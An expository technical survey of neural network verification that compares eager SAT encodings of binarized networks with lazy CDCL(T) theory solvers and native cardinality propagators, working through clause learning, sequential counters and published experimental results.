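# Eager SAT encodings and lazy theory solvers for verifying neural networks

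## The question a verifier answers, and two ways to give it to a solver

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in some set, or finding an input on which it fails. Testing cannot prove that the requirement holds across a range of real-valued inputs, because the range is infinite and each test checks only one input. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a certain output of the network must stay below a threshold if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In image classification, slight changes to a picture should not change its label.

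Verifiers take much of their method from automated logic, which offers two ways to give a question to a solver. An eager method translates the whole question, including the arithmetic, into Boolean logic and gives it to a general Boolean solver. A lazy method leaves the arithmetic to a specialised procedure, which the Boolean solver calls as it searches. Both methods are older than neural network verification, and neither is better in general on other kinds of problem.

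### The verification query

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, which presents a verifier of that name, give the usual formal statement. A network is a function N from n real inputs to m real outputs. A verification query adds a condition φ on the inputs and a condition ψ on the outputs, both built from linear equations and inequalities, and asks:

Is there an x such that φ(x) and ψ(N(x)) both hold?

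Here ψ describes the forbidden outputs. The answer is *sat* when such an x exists, and x is then a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network on it. The answer is *unsat* when there is no such x, and the property then holds. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) instead states the property as "the input condition implies the output condition". Negating the output condition turns this into a query, so *sat* means that the property fails.

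Local robustness is the standard example. It involves a classifier that computes one score per class, a picture x₀ with correct class c, and a small radius ε. The input condition φ holds when each pixel of x differs from the same pixel of x₀ by at most ε, which takes two linear inequalities per pixel. The output condition ψ holds when some other class j scores at least as high as c. With ten classes, ψ is a disjunction of nine inequalities, which a tool can check in one query or split into nine smaller ones.

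The query is a problem for logic as well as numerical optimisation because the activation function in many networks introduces a two-way choice at each neuron. Each neuron first forms a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, which is a linear operation. In many networks it then applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), y = max(z, 0). The neuron is either active, with z ≥ 0 and y = z, or inactive, with z < 0 and y = 0. Once the phase of every neuron is fixed, only linear constraints remain, and linear programming can solve those in polynomial time. But a network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2³⁰⁰ phase patterns. Answering the query therefore means deciding whether any consistent combination of these choices exists, which is what satisfiability solvers are designed to do. For ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete, as Duong and colleagues recall, so no known method avoids exponential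 time in the worst case.

### SAT and one round of clause learning

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a formula true. Solvers expect the formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a conjunction of clauses. A clause is a disjunction of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation, so every clause needs at least one true literal. Modern solvers search by conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). An example that Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Tinelli (2006), in *Solving SAT and SAT Modulo Theories*, use to explain the method has six variables and four clauses, here with letters for their numbers:

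- not p, or q
- not r, or s
- not t, or not u
- not q, or not t, or u

The solver starts by deciding a value, say p true. The clause "not p, or q" now has only one literal left that can satisfy it, so q must be true, a step called unit propagation. The solver next decides r true, and s follows. It then decides t true, and the third clause forces u to be false. Every literal of the fourth clause is now false, which is a conflict.

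CDCL works out why the conflict arose before it backtracks, whereas plain backtracking would just undo the last decision and flip t. The variable u was false because of the third clause, and combining the third and fourth clauses eliminates u, leaving "not q, or not t". This new clause follows from the formula and does not contain r or s. Had it been present from the start, the solver would have set t to false immediately after q. So the solver adds the clause, jumps back to that point, discards the irrelevant decision on r, and sets t to false. The clause can stay for the rest of the search and prune every other branch in which q and t are both true. If a conflict arises with no decisions left to undo, the formula is unsatisfiable. By 2006, solvers of this kind could handle industrial problems with millions of clauses.

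### Theories and theory solvers

A propositional clause cannot contain the inequality x > 3, but a formula in satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) can, because its atoms may be statements in a background theory such as linear arithmetic over the reals. The lazy architecture for SMT, CDCL(T), treats each atom as a Boolean variable and uses a SAT solver to search over assignments to these variables. (Older papers use the name DPLL(T), after the Davis-Putnam-Logemann-Loveland procedure from which CDCL descends.) A theory solver checks whether the resulting literals are consistent with the theory. It only handles conjunctions of literals, since the SAT solver handles the disjunctions.

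The interface between the SAT solver and the theory solver has three operations, which Hadarean, Bansal and colleagues describe for fixed-width integer arithmetic in *A Tale Of Two Solvers*. The theory solver *checks* whether the literals set so far are consistent. It *propagates* by returning further literals that those literals force. It *explains* a conflict or a propagated literal by returning a subset of the earlier literals that is enough to imply it, which the SAT solver can turn into a clause. The theory solver also has to work incrementally, without starting again whenever the SAT solver adds or retracts a literal.

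A small network from Duong and colleagues puts all three to use. The inputs are x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

- x₃ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- x₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- x₅ = −x₃ + x₄ − 1

The property is that x₅ never exceeds 0, so the query is x₅ > 0. Two Boolean variables stand for the phases of x₃ and x₄. Before either is set, the theory solver computes a rough upper bound of 1 on x₅, which leaves a violation possible. The SAT solver then decides that x₄ is inactive, which lowers the bound to −1 and causes a conflict. That decision alone explains the conflict, so the SAT solver learns the clause "x₄ is active". With x₄ active, the theory solver derives that x₃ is at least 0.5 and propagates that x₃ is active too, so the search never has to split on x₃. The whole network is now linear, and x₅ equals 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is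 at most −0.5. This is a conflict with no decisions left to undo, so the answer is unsat.

General-purpose SMT solvers still work this way. *Sundance* (2026), a paper on a solver for program verification, describes a SAT solver that searches the Boolean skeleton while theory modules return conflict clauses and sometimes other valid clauses to guide the search.

### One clause, before the search or during it

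The two approaches differ in when the SAT solver receives the facts of arithmetic. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Sebastiani and colleagues, 2021) defines the eager approach as translating the input into a Boolean formula, with enough consequences of the theory included to make the formula satisfiable exactly when the input is. The lazy approach embeds a theory solver in the SAT solver instead.

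Let a stand for x > 3 and b for x < 2, and let p be an ordinary Boolean variable. Consider the formula

(a or p) and (b or not p).

An eager translation adds the clause "not a, or not b" before the search starts, because no number x is both above 3 (a) and below 2 (b). Without that clause, the SAT solver could return an assignment with a and b both true. No x matches that assignment, so the answer "sat" would not show that a solution exists.

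A lazy solver starts with the two original clauses. If it decides a and then b, the theory solver rejects the pair and returns "not a, or not b" as the explanation. The SAT solver learns this clause, makes b and p false, and can finish with x = 4. If it decides p first, b must be true, and if it next sets a to false, it finishes with x = 1 without ever learning the clause. With theory propagation, the theory solver returns "not b" as soon as a is true, and generates the clause only if a later conflict needs a reason for "not b".

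Suppose a formula compares the same variable with n thresholds, using the atoms x > c₁, x > c₂, …, x > cₙ in increasing order of threshold. (The atom x < 2 fits this form, as the negation of x ≥ 2.) Any real value of x makes these atoms true up to some point in the list and false after it, so only n + 1 of the 2ⁿ patterns of truth values are consistent. An eager encoding can rule out the others with n − 1 clauses, one for each implication from an atom to the one before it. Using an implication for every pair shortens the chains of propagation but takes n(n − 1)/2 clauses. A lazy solver adds only the clauses its conflicts require, and their number depends on the explanations it gets.

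| Method | Clauses added | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eager, neighbouring thresholds | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Eager, every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |
| Lazy, explanations with two literals | 0 to n(n − 1)/2 | 0 to 45 | 0 to 4,950 |
| Lazy, whole assignment as explanation | 0 to 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 0 to 1,013 | 0 to about 10³⁰ |

The last row describes a theory solver that can detect an inconsistency but cannot identify which literals cause it, so each of its clauses excludes only one pattern. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues likewise warn that negating a whole assignment can give a clause with thousands of literals when four literals in the assignment are already inconsistent.

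The eager method has little trouble with constraints on one variable, because a SAT solver can process a chain of 99 short clauses with almost no extra work. Lazy solvers often add such clauses in advance too, which Barrett and colleagues call static learning. The clauses are optional in a lazy solver because the theory solver would detect any inconsistency without them.

When atoms relate several variables, the encoder may have to add atoms that the formula doesn't contain. For example, x − y ≤ 2 and y − z ≤ 4 imply x − z ≤ 6, and if x − z occurs nowhere in the formula, the encoder may need a new atom for it so that longer chains of reasoning go through. Barrett and colleagues state that the worst-case number of constraints needed to encode these implications is cubic in the number of atoms when every atom is an equality, exponential for differences of two variables, and doubly exponential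 for arbitrary linear inequalities. The doubly exponential growth arises because the encoder eliminates variables one at a time by pairing every lower bound with every upper bound, and they report that it does seem to occur in practice. The weighted sum in a neuron is an arbitrary linear constraint, often with hundreds of terms.

### Which networks fit into clauses

Some networks avoid this growth because their values are discrete. In a binarized neural network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. A neuron with n inputs outputs +1 when its weighted sum plus a bias β is at least 0. Each product of a weight and an input is also +1 or −1, so a single literal can represent it, namely the input variable if the weight is +1 and its negation if the weight is −1. If h of these literals are true, the weighted sum is h − (n − h) = 2h − n. The neuron therefore outputs +1 exactly when at least k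 of the n literals are true, where k is (n − β)/2 rounded up. A constraint that defines a Boolean variable in this way is called a reified cardinality constraint. If the network's inputs are also discrete, no arithmetic on real numbers remains.

A quantized network computes with integers of fixed width, typically 8 bits or fewer. Bit-blasting encodes such a network exactly by replacing each integer operation with its Boolean circuit.

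A network over the real numbers has no fixed set of bits to encode. A finite Boolean formula still exists in principle, because finitely many atoms have finitely many truth patterns, but writing out which patterns are consistent leads to the doubly exponential case. One could instead encode the floating-point operations that the deployed network performs. That encoding would be finite and exact, but it would need a floating-point multiplier and adder for almost every weight. Work on real-valued networks therefore keeps the arithmetic outside the clauses.

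### The range of designs

Eager and lazy are the ends of a range, and network verifiers occupy at least four places on it.

At the eager end, the tool produces a CNF formula and runs any unmodified SAT solver on it, so it benefits from improvements in SAT solving without extra work. The designer's work is in the encoding. For example, the sequential counter is a common way to turn "at least k of n" into clauses.

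A small change from that approach is to give the SAT solver itself a new kind of constraint. *To Encode or to Propagate?*, by Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, describes this for the requirement that at most k of n variables are true. The solver stores the constraint without translating it into clauses. Once k variables are true, it sets the rest to false, and it builds the clause that justifies this only if a later conflict depends on it. A native constraint like this is in effect a small theory solver that needs no arithmetic over the reals.

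CDCL(T) pairs a SAT solver with a full arithmetic solver. A general SMT solver gives every atom a Boolean variable, but PICID, which verifies ReLU networks, does this only for the phases of the neurons. It leaves all other linear constraints to the theory solver, an existing network verifier called Marabou.

The last design has no SAT solver. Branch and bound splits a query into subcases, usually by fixing the phase of a neuron, computes guaranteed bounds on the output in each subcase, and discards those whose bounds exclude a violation. The splitting resembles the decisions of CDCL, but when a subcase closes, a plain branch-and-bound search does not learn a clause recording which choices were responsible. Isac and colleagues observe that most modern network verifiers do not follow the CDCL(T) architecture, and either mix the Boolean and arithmetic layers completely or pass very little information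 between them. Verifiers with and without CDCL are both still in use. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes NeuralSAT, which combines CDCL with a theory solver based on bounds, and nnenum, which computes the sets of values that each layer can reach.

### Four measures

Running times alone are not enough to compare these designs, because they depend on the quality of the code as well as the design. Four quantities account for most of the differences.

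*Size* is the number of variables and clauses the solver must hold. It depends heavily on whether the encoding may introduce auxiliary variables. Without them, stating that at least 50 of 100 literals are true requires a clause for every set of 51 literals, about 10²⁹ clauses, whereas a counter with auxiliary variables needs some thousands. But size alone doesn't determine how hard an encoding is to solve. Barrett and colleagues note that SAT solvers quickly solve some very large encodings of difference constraints, because almost all the clauses have an especially easy form.

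*Propagation strength* is the share of forced consequences that the method derives without guessing. An encoding can be correct and still propagate poorly. Ideally, unit propagation finds every literal that a single constraint forces under the current assignment, and good encodings of cardinality constraints achieve this. Even then, propagation may miss consequences that follow only from two constraints together.

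The *time each check takes* favors the other approach. Visiting a clause takes very little time, while a theory solver may run a linear program or, for fixed-width integers, a second SAT solver. Calling the theory solver early catches dead ends sooner, but many of the calls find nothing. Native constraints also have drawbacks. According to Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and colleagues, in *Speeding up Pseudo-Boolean Propagation*, no single technique for propagating linear inequalities over Boolean variables is best for every constraint.

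The *quality of explanations* determines how much of the search space each conflict removes. Shorter explanations generally remove more, and Hadarean and colleagues found that their lazy solver's conflict explanations were sometimes ten times longer than necessary. The terms available for explanations also matter. In one of their examples, each of several variables can take two forms, both ending in the bit 0, and the formula also requires one of the variables to end in 1. An eager solver has a Boolean variable for that last bit and may learn directly that it is 0. The lazy solver can express conflicts only in terms of the original atoms, so it has to refute every combination of forms separately.

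Abío and colleagues give an extreme case in which several of these measures conflict. Two constraints on the same n variables require that at most n/2 are true and that more than n/2 are true. A solver that could add the two inequalities would find the contradiction in one step. But if each constraint has its own native propagator, neither propagator takes the other constraint into account, and the search ends only after the solver has generated every possible explanation, of which there are 352,716 for n = 20. The native version is tiny, its checks are fast and each propagator is perfect for its own constraint, yet it does far worse than an encoding with auxiliary variables, for which a proof of polynomial length exists.

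That construction is artificial, but the same authors found that each method was faster on some practical problems when both used the same SAT solver. On a set of fault-diagnosis problems, each with one very large cardinality constraint, the encoding was at least 1.5 times faster in 92% of cases. On tomography problems with many constraints, the native version was at least 1.5 times faster in 86% of cases. The difference seems to come from how often explanations repeat. In every tomography problem, most of the constraints produced explanations that were 80 to 95% repeats, so only a small part of the full encoding was needed. In the diagnosis problems the explanations were mostly new, and the native solver was slowly writing out a bad encoding. A hybrid that began with native constraints and encoded only those producing many different explanations came close to the better method on nearly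 every set.

The comparison by Hadarean and colleagues shows how much the result can depend on the choice of problems. They built an eager and a lazy solver for fixed-width integers into the same SMT system, with the same preprocessing, and ran both on 3,786 problems. The eager solver finished 2,912 and the lazy one 3,442, while running the two side by side solved 3,549. The lazy solver's entire lead comes from one family of 672 problems. It finished all of them, while the eager solver finished 132. On the remaining problems, the eager solver finished 2,780 and the lazy one 2,770.

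## A binarized network translated entirely into clauses

Fully binarized networks suit the eager method best, because their real-valued parameters disappear in the translation. In *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2018) published what they believed to be the first exact encoding of a deep network as a Boolean formula. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess independently developed another. Each solution of the formula pairs an input with the output the network computes for it, so a sat or unsat answer holds for the network itself and not just for an approximation.

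### From three operations to one threshold

A neuron that has only weights of ±1 and a bias outputs +1 exactly when at least k of its n literals are true. Practical binarized layers contain one more operation, so a neuron computes its output in three steps:

- The linear layer computes y = a·x + b, where each weight in a is +1 or −1 and the bias b is a real number.
- Batch normalization, a rescaling that makes training more stable, computes z = α(y − μ)/σ + γ. After training, α, μ, σ and γ are real constants, and σ is positive.
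- The sign function outputs +1 if z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise.

Only the sign of z matters, so all the constants can move to one side. If α is positive, z ≥ 0 exactly when

a·x ≥ μ − b − σγ/α.

The left side is always an integer, so rounding the right side up to an integer C changes nothing. The neuron still tests whether at least k literals are true, where k is now (C + n)/2 rounded up. A negative α reverses the inequality, which changes "at least" to "at most". If α is zero, the neuron is constant.

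An example comes from a later paper by some of the same researchers, Narodytska, Zhang and colleagues (2020), *In Search for a SAT-Friendly Binarized Neural Network Architecture*. A neuron has weights 1, −1 and 1, with b = 0, α = γ = 0.1 and μ = σ = 1. Then C = 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, and k is 3/2 rounded up, which is 2. The neuron is therefore

y ↔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2).

Another neuron in the same layer has weights −1, −1 and 1, with μ = −1 and γ = 0.2. This gives C = −3 and k = 0, so the neuron outputs +1 on every input and needs no constraint.

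### The property

The output layer computes the class scores, again with weights of ±1 and a real bias. To compare class j with the correct class c, the encoding subtracts one score from the other. Where the two classes give a neuron the same weight, its terms cancel, and where the weights differ, the terms add up to twice the neuron's value. If the weights differ in m places and h of the corresponding literals are true, class j scores at least as high as c exactly when

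h ≥ m/2 + (b_c − b_j)/4.

Rounding up the right side makes this another reified cardinality constraint. The general encoding compares all pairs of classes, but a robustness check needs only the comparisons with c and one clause requiring at least one of them to be true.

Each pixel is an integer that may change by at most ε and must stay within the valid range of gray levels. A standard conversion turns these constraints into clauses, but Narodytska and colleagues avoided most of this work in their experiments by adding a first layer that turns each gray pixel into a single bit. In the 2018 experiments, this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Their 2020 paper explains how ε then enters the formula. Suppose a pixel's bit switches from 0 to 1 at gray level 100, and ε is 3. A pixel at level 90 can reach at most 93, so its bit is a constant 0. A pixel at level 98 can land on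 either side of the threshold, so its bit is a free variable. Because each pixel can change independently, any values the solver picks for the free bits correspond to an allowed image.

### A counter made of clauses

The remaining task is to write "at least k of n" in clauses. Sinz, in *Towards an Optimal CNF Encoding of Boolean Cardinality Constraints*, introduced the sequential counter, which goes through the literals l₁, …, lₙ in order and keeps a running total. The auxiliary variable s(i, j) is true when at least j of the first i literals are true. That happens if the total had already reached j before literal i, or if it stood at j − 1 or more and literal i is true:

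s(i, j) ↔ s(i−1, j) or (lᵢ and s(i−1, j−1)).

The count starts with s(1, 1) ↔ l₁, and s(1, j) is false for every j above 1. It ends with y ↔ s(n, k). Each equivalence becomes four short clauses, or three when j is 1.

The example neuron has the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and x₃, with k = 2. Encoding it takes two auxiliary variables and ten clauses. The variable p means that at least one of the first two literals is true, and q means that both are.

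| Definition | Clauses |
|---|---|
| p ↔ (x₁ or not x₂) | (not x₁, or p); (x₂, or p); (not p, or x₁, or not x₂) |
| q ↔ (x₁ and not x₂) | (not q, or x₁); (not q, or not x₂); (q, or not x₁, or x₂) |
| y ↔ (q or (x₃ and p)) | (not q, or y); (not x₃, or not p, or y); (not y, or q, or x₃); (not y, or q, or p) |

For a neuron this small, the direct encoding without auxiliary variables is shorter. Three clauses make y true when any two literals are true, and three make y false when any two are false. For a threshold of k out of n literals, however, the direct encoding needs a clause for every set of k literals and another for every set of n − k + 1, so the number of clauses explodes when n = 100 and k = 50. The counter grows only in proportion to n times k, and for that neuron it defines 5,000 auxiliary variables and just under 20,000 clauses.

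Cardinality networks, which Abío, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe in *A Parametric Approach for Smaller and Better Encodings of Cardinality Constraints*, are smaller still. They sort the literals instead of counting them. Each network is built from components with two inputs and two outputs, one true if either input is true and the other true if both are. Arranged as in merge sort, these components move all the true values to the front, so output k is true exactly when at least k inputs are. The constraint uses only the outputs up to a certain position, so the network can leave out the rest of the sorted list, and its size grows as n log² k.

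A parallel counter uses a circuit of adders to sum the literals in binary. It is the smallest of these encodings, but unit propagation through it can miss forced literals.

The table compares the encodings on the constraint "at most k of n literals are true". Encoding a neuron takes about twice as many clauses, because it also needs an output variable that is true exactly when the constraint holds.

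| Encoding | Auxiliary variables | Clauses | Clauses for n = 100, k = 50 | Does unit propagation find every forced literal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | none | one per set of k + 1 literals | about 10²⁹ | yes |
| Sequential counter | (n − 1)k | 2nk + n − 3k − 1 | 9,949 | yes |
| Cardinality network | order n log² k | order n log² k | varies with construction | yes |
| Parallel counter | 2n − 2 | at most 7n − 3⌊log₂ n⌋ − 6 | at most 676 | no |

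A smaller encoding is not always faster. Abío and colleagues got much better solver performance by combining the direct encoding for small pieces with sorting for large ones. But in *A comparison of encodings for cardinality constraints in a SAT solver*, Wynn (2018) tested the sequential counter against a tree-based and a sorting-based encoding on a range of combinatorial problems and found that the sequential counter was the fastest. He notes that earlier studies disagree about which encoding is best.

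### What the solver can infer from it

With the sequential counter, propagation finds every value that a single constraint forces. In the example neuron, suppose the solver has set y to true and x₁ to false. It can then derive both remaining inputs without guessing. Since q requires x₁, q must be false. The clause "not y, or q, or x₃" then forces x₃ to be true, and "not y, or q, or p" forces p to be true. With p true and x₁ false, "not p, or x₁, or not x₂" forces x₂ to be false.

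This only works once y has a value. If x₁ is false and y is still open, the solver can deduce nothing, because x₂ and x₃ can take any values and y can be set to match. Narodytska and colleagues identify this as a main weakness of the encoding. Almost every constraint in it is an equivalence with a neuron's output, and that output usually has no value yet, so the solver has to search deep before it reaches a conflict. Most contradictions come from the limits on the pixels at one end of the network and the requirement of a wrong label at the other, and the search has to connect the two through several layers of equivalences whose outputs are still open.

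The encoding also repeats work, because each neuron in a layer counts the same inputs with its own counter. Two neurons could share part of a count wherever their weights follow the same pattern, but the signs in an ordinary trained layer follow no common pattern, so neurons can share little.

The more visible drawback is the size of the formulas. The 2018 networks had 500 neurons in their hidden layers, and their formulas averaged about 1.4 million variables and 5 million clauses. The largest had 3 million variables and 12 million clauses. If all 784 pixels had been free, a first-layer neuron with a threshold near the middle would have needed about 300,000 auxiliary variables, and the layer's 200 neurons about 60 million. The formulas presumably stayed far smaller because a small ε leaves most of the input bits constant, and constant bits drop out of the count.

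### The 2018 experiments

*Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) gives the rule of thumb that when a problem has many more linear constraints than clauses, a dedicated integer programming, constraint programming or SMT solver usually beats any SAT encoding. This counts against translating a binarized network entirely into clauses, because the network consists almost entirely of linear constraints. The natural alternative is integer linear programming (ILP), which solves linear inequalities over whole numbers.

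Narodytska and colleagues made that comparison in 2018. They trained networks with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons on three sets of handwritten digit images: the standard MNIST set, a version with rotated digits, and a version with photographic backgrounds. The networks classified 95.7%, 71% and 70% of test images correctly, respectively. The researchers took 200 correctly classified images from each set and asked whether changing each pixel by at most 1, 3 or 5 gray levels could change the label. Each query had a 300-second limit.

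They ran three methods. The first gave the clauses to the SAT solver Glucose, and the second gave an ILP version of the same constraints to the solver SCIP. The third was a guided search that splits the formula after the first layer. One SAT query finds an allowed input and the first layer's outputs for it. Another checks whether the rest of the network can turn those outputs into a wrong label. If it can't, the solver extracts a subset of the outputs that is enough to rule out a wrong label, and adds a clause excluding that subset to the first half of the formula. This is close to the lazy architecture, with a SAT solver in place of the theory solver and the extracted subset as its explanation.

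| Queries solved, out of 600 | SAT | ILP | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard digits | 558 | 443 | 540 |
| Rotated digits | 568 | 450 | 593 |
| Photographic backgrounds | 402 | 280 | 426 |

The SAT solver beat the ILP solver on every set and at every size of change, probably because ILP solvers prune the search by letting 0/1 variables take fractional values, which works badly for a neuron. With k = 50 and 49 of 100 literals true, y must be 0, but the usual linear formulation lets y take any value up to 0.98 when fractions are allowed. The guided search won on two of the three sets, and its average time on the queries it solved was lower than the plain SAT method's on almost all of them.

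Proofs became much harder to find as ε grew. On the images with photographic backgrounds, the SAT solver proved 138 of 200 images robust to changes of one gray level, and the ILP solver proved 96. At five gray levels, the SAT solver solved 104 queries, but only 3 of its answers were proofs and the other 101 were counterexamples. Part of the drop in proofs is unavoidable, because fewer images are robust to larger changes. But the solver also left 96 queries unanswered after 300 seconds.

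The experiment is a fair but narrow test of eager encoding. Both solvers received exact versions of the same constraints and the same time limit, but SCIP was the only ILP solver. The experiment also did not include a SAT solver that handles cardinality constraints natively, as MiniSatCS and CryptoMiniSat-BNN later did for these networks.

### Training networks for the solver

Two years later, in the 2020 paper, Narodytska and colleagues modified the network's training in two ways instead of changing the solver.

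The first was to allow weights of zero. During training, each weight's sign comes from an underlying real value, and the new procedure sets the weight to 0 if that value is below a small threshold. Each zero removes a literal from the neuron's constraint. If the weights 1, −1, 1 of the example neuron become 1, 0, 0, the constraint shrinks from ten clauses to the statement that y equals x₁.

The other change was a penalty that pushes neurons towards a constant output. Bound propagation gives a lower and an upper bound on z for each neuron. If both bounds have the same sign, the neuron's output is known, and the encoder can replace the equivalence with a constant. This change directly addresses the weak propagation, and it fixed the outputs of about 40% of the neurons on average.

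The networks were larger than in 2018, with hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and 623,000 parameters. When parameters were allowed to be zero, the network for the standard digits had only 32,000 nonzero parameters, and its accuracy fell from 96.5% to 96.4%. Accuracy rose on the other two image sets, one of clothing and one of digits with photographic backgrounds. A further penalty on large weights reduced the standard digit network to 20,000 nonzero parameters, with 96.0% accuracy. For changes of up to five gray levels, the formulas now averaged between 8,000 and 63,000 variables, instead of more than a million.

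Glucose solved at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds in all but one setting. On ordinarily trained networks it solved none, mostly because the encoding program ran out of its 10 gigabytes of memory before the search began. The penalty for constant outputs made solving three to six times faster. The commercial ILP solver CPLEX, with its default settings, also benefited from the new training but solved fewer queries than Glucose.

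These gains require replacing the network, so they don't help anyone who has to verify an existing one. A network that is easier to verify is not necessarily safer. On the standard digits with changes of up to five gray levels, the solver found counterexamples for 13 of 100 images when the network had sparse weights and the penalty on large weights, and for 43 when it also had the penalty for constant outputs.

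### Counting counterexamples

One can use a Boolean formula to answer more than yes-or-no questions. To check whether a compressed network still behaves like the original, for example, one can encode both with the same input and search for an input on which their outputs differ. One can also count a formula's solutions. Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* to count the inputs on which a binarized network misbehaves. They reason that a trained classifier will nearly always have some adversarial inputs, so it matters more whether there are many.

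If one input corresponds to several solutions that differ only in auxiliary variables, the answer to a yes-or-no query is unaffected, but a count of inputs can be too high. Encoders often save clauses by writing only one direction of each equivalence, which can leave auxiliary variables undetermined. Baluta and colleagues give the example of using a sorting component to require that two inputs both be true. Only one input pair qualifies, but the formula has two solutions because nothing determines the component's other output. Wynn found that the number of such duplicates can be very large.

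To fix this, they count solutions only by the values of the input variables. The count is correct if every real solution extends to a solution of the clauses and every solution of the clauses restricts to a real one. They prove that cardinality networks have this property and that combining the constraints of many neurons preserves it.

Exact counting is still infeasible in general because it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any Boolean formula. The tool NPAQ therefore uses an approximate counter, ApproxMC3. The counter adds random constraints that divide the solutions into cells of roughly equal size, uses a SAT solver to count the solutions in one cell by listing them, and multiplies that count by the number of cells. With NPAQ's settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count.

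NPAQ answered 97.1% of 1,056 counting queries within 24 hours each, on 84 networks with one to three hidden layers and at most about 51,000 parameters. The robustness queries used 30 digit images reduced to 10 by 10 black or white pixels, and counted the misclassified images within a few pixel flips of each. Among images within two flips, 11.1% were adversarial for a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, and 13.2% for the largest and most accurate network. A yes-or-no query would return "sat" for either network if an original had even one adversarial neighbor, so it could not have shown how common such images are.

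Robustness is not the best demonstration of the method, though. There are only 5,051 ways to flip at most two of 100 pixels, and running the network on all of them would give the exact count almost immediately. Even five flips allow only about 75 million images. Baluta and colleagues also report that adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, increased the number of adversarial inputs in 11 of 16 cases. The guarantee is too loose to confirm some of these differences, such as 561 against 615.

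The method is more useful when there are too many inputs to list. One set of queries concerned networks that an attacker had altered to output a chosen label for any image containing a certain pattern, and 2⁹⁶ images contain it. The researchers saved each altered network at three stages of the attack and looked for the stage at which the attack worked best. The best stage according to a count over all those images matched the best stage on a test set in only 10 of 20 cases. Another set of queries used census records with 2⁶⁶ possible inputs. In one network, changing only the gender field from female to male raised the predicted income for about 9% of all possible records and lowered it for about 2%. These percentages give every possible record equal weight, including many that describe no real person.

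Random sampling could also estimate shares of this size. Counting is more useful for rare events, where sampling needs an impractical number of trials to give the same guarantee. The SAT-friendly networks of 2020 made counting much faster. With a limit of 600 seconds instead of 24 hours, Narodytska and colleagues got counts for about 80% of the images that had adversarial inputs, on networks that started out with more than ten times as many parameters as the largest in the 2019 tests.

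## The same networks with the neuron built into the SAT solver

A binarized neuron only has to count true literals, and a SAT solver can be extended to do this directly instead of using clauses that encode a counter. The solver then stores each neuron y ↔ (l₁ + … + lₙ ≥ k) as a list of n literals, a threshold k and an output y. A neuron with n = 100 and k = 50 takes one line of the input file instead of the sequential counter's nearly 20,000 clauses. Like any theory solver, the added code has to check, propagate and explain.

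### Two counters per neuron

CryptoMiniSat-BNN, the solver by Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), tracks t, the number of true literals in each neuron, and u, the number of unassigned ones. When a variable gets a value, the solver visits every neuron that contains it, lowers u by one, and raises t by one if the literal is now true. Backtracking restores the old numbers. The final count of true literals must lie between t and t + u, so the solver can find every value the neuron forces by comparing these two bounds with k.

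| Output y | Counters | Result | Clause that explains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | t ≥ k | y is true | y, or the negations of k true literals |
| open | t + u < k | y is false | not y, or n − k + 1 false literals |
| true | t + u = k | all open literals are true | not y, or the n − k false literals, or the inferred literal |
| true | t + u < k | conflict | not y, or n − k + 1 false literals |
| false | t = k − 1 | all open literals are false | y, or the negations of the k − 1 true literals, or the negation of the inferred literal |
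| false | t ≥ k | conflict | y, or the negations of k true literals |

The neuron y ↔ (x₁ + ¬x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2) has n = 3 and k = 2, and it starts with t = 0 and u = 3. If the solver sets y to true and x₁ to false, u drops to 2 and t + u equals k. Both remaining literals must then be true, so x₂ is false and x₃ is true. The clauses of the sequential counter give the same two values, but only after unit propagation has passed through the auxiliary variables. If y is unassigned and the solver sets x₁ to true and x₂ to false, t reaches 2 and y must be true, whatever the value of x₃.

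These rules derive exactly the values that unit propagation derives in a sequential counter, so a native neuron also forces few values until its output has a value. Any gain has to come from the smaller formula, steps that take less computation, and the explanations.

Some encodings propagate less than the counters. An obvious way to make a cardinality constraint depend on y is to encode the bare constraint and add "not y" to every clause. According to *Efficient Encodings of Conditional Cardinality Constraints* (2018), most well-known encodings then no longer propagate fully. While y is unassigned, the extra literal stops the clauses from setting any auxiliary variable, so the count never advances, and the solver can fail to infer "not y" even when the inputs already rule out y.

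### Explanations on demand

The solver builds the clause that explains an inference only when conflict analysis reaches the inferred value, and it uses only literals that were assigned before the inference.

Yang and colleagues give a small unsatisfiable formula that shows the whole process. It contains the example neuron, the clauses ¬y, x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ and ¬x₁ ∨ x₃, and a parity constraint that requires an odd number of the literals x₁, ¬x₂ and ¬x₃ to be true. The solver starts with y false and decides x₃ true. Now t = k − 1 = 1, so x₁ must be false and x₂ must be true, which violates the clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂.

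During conflict analysis, the solver writes two clauses to explain the values of x₁ and x₂: "y, or not x₃, or not x₁" and "y, or not x₃, or x₂". Combining them with the violated clause and "not y" gives "not x₃", which the solver learns. With x₃ false, the clause "not x₁, or x₃" makes x₁ false, and then "x₁, or not x₂" makes x₂ false. Two of the three literals in the parity constraint are now true, and this even number violates the constraint. The solver has no decision left to undo, so it returns unsat.

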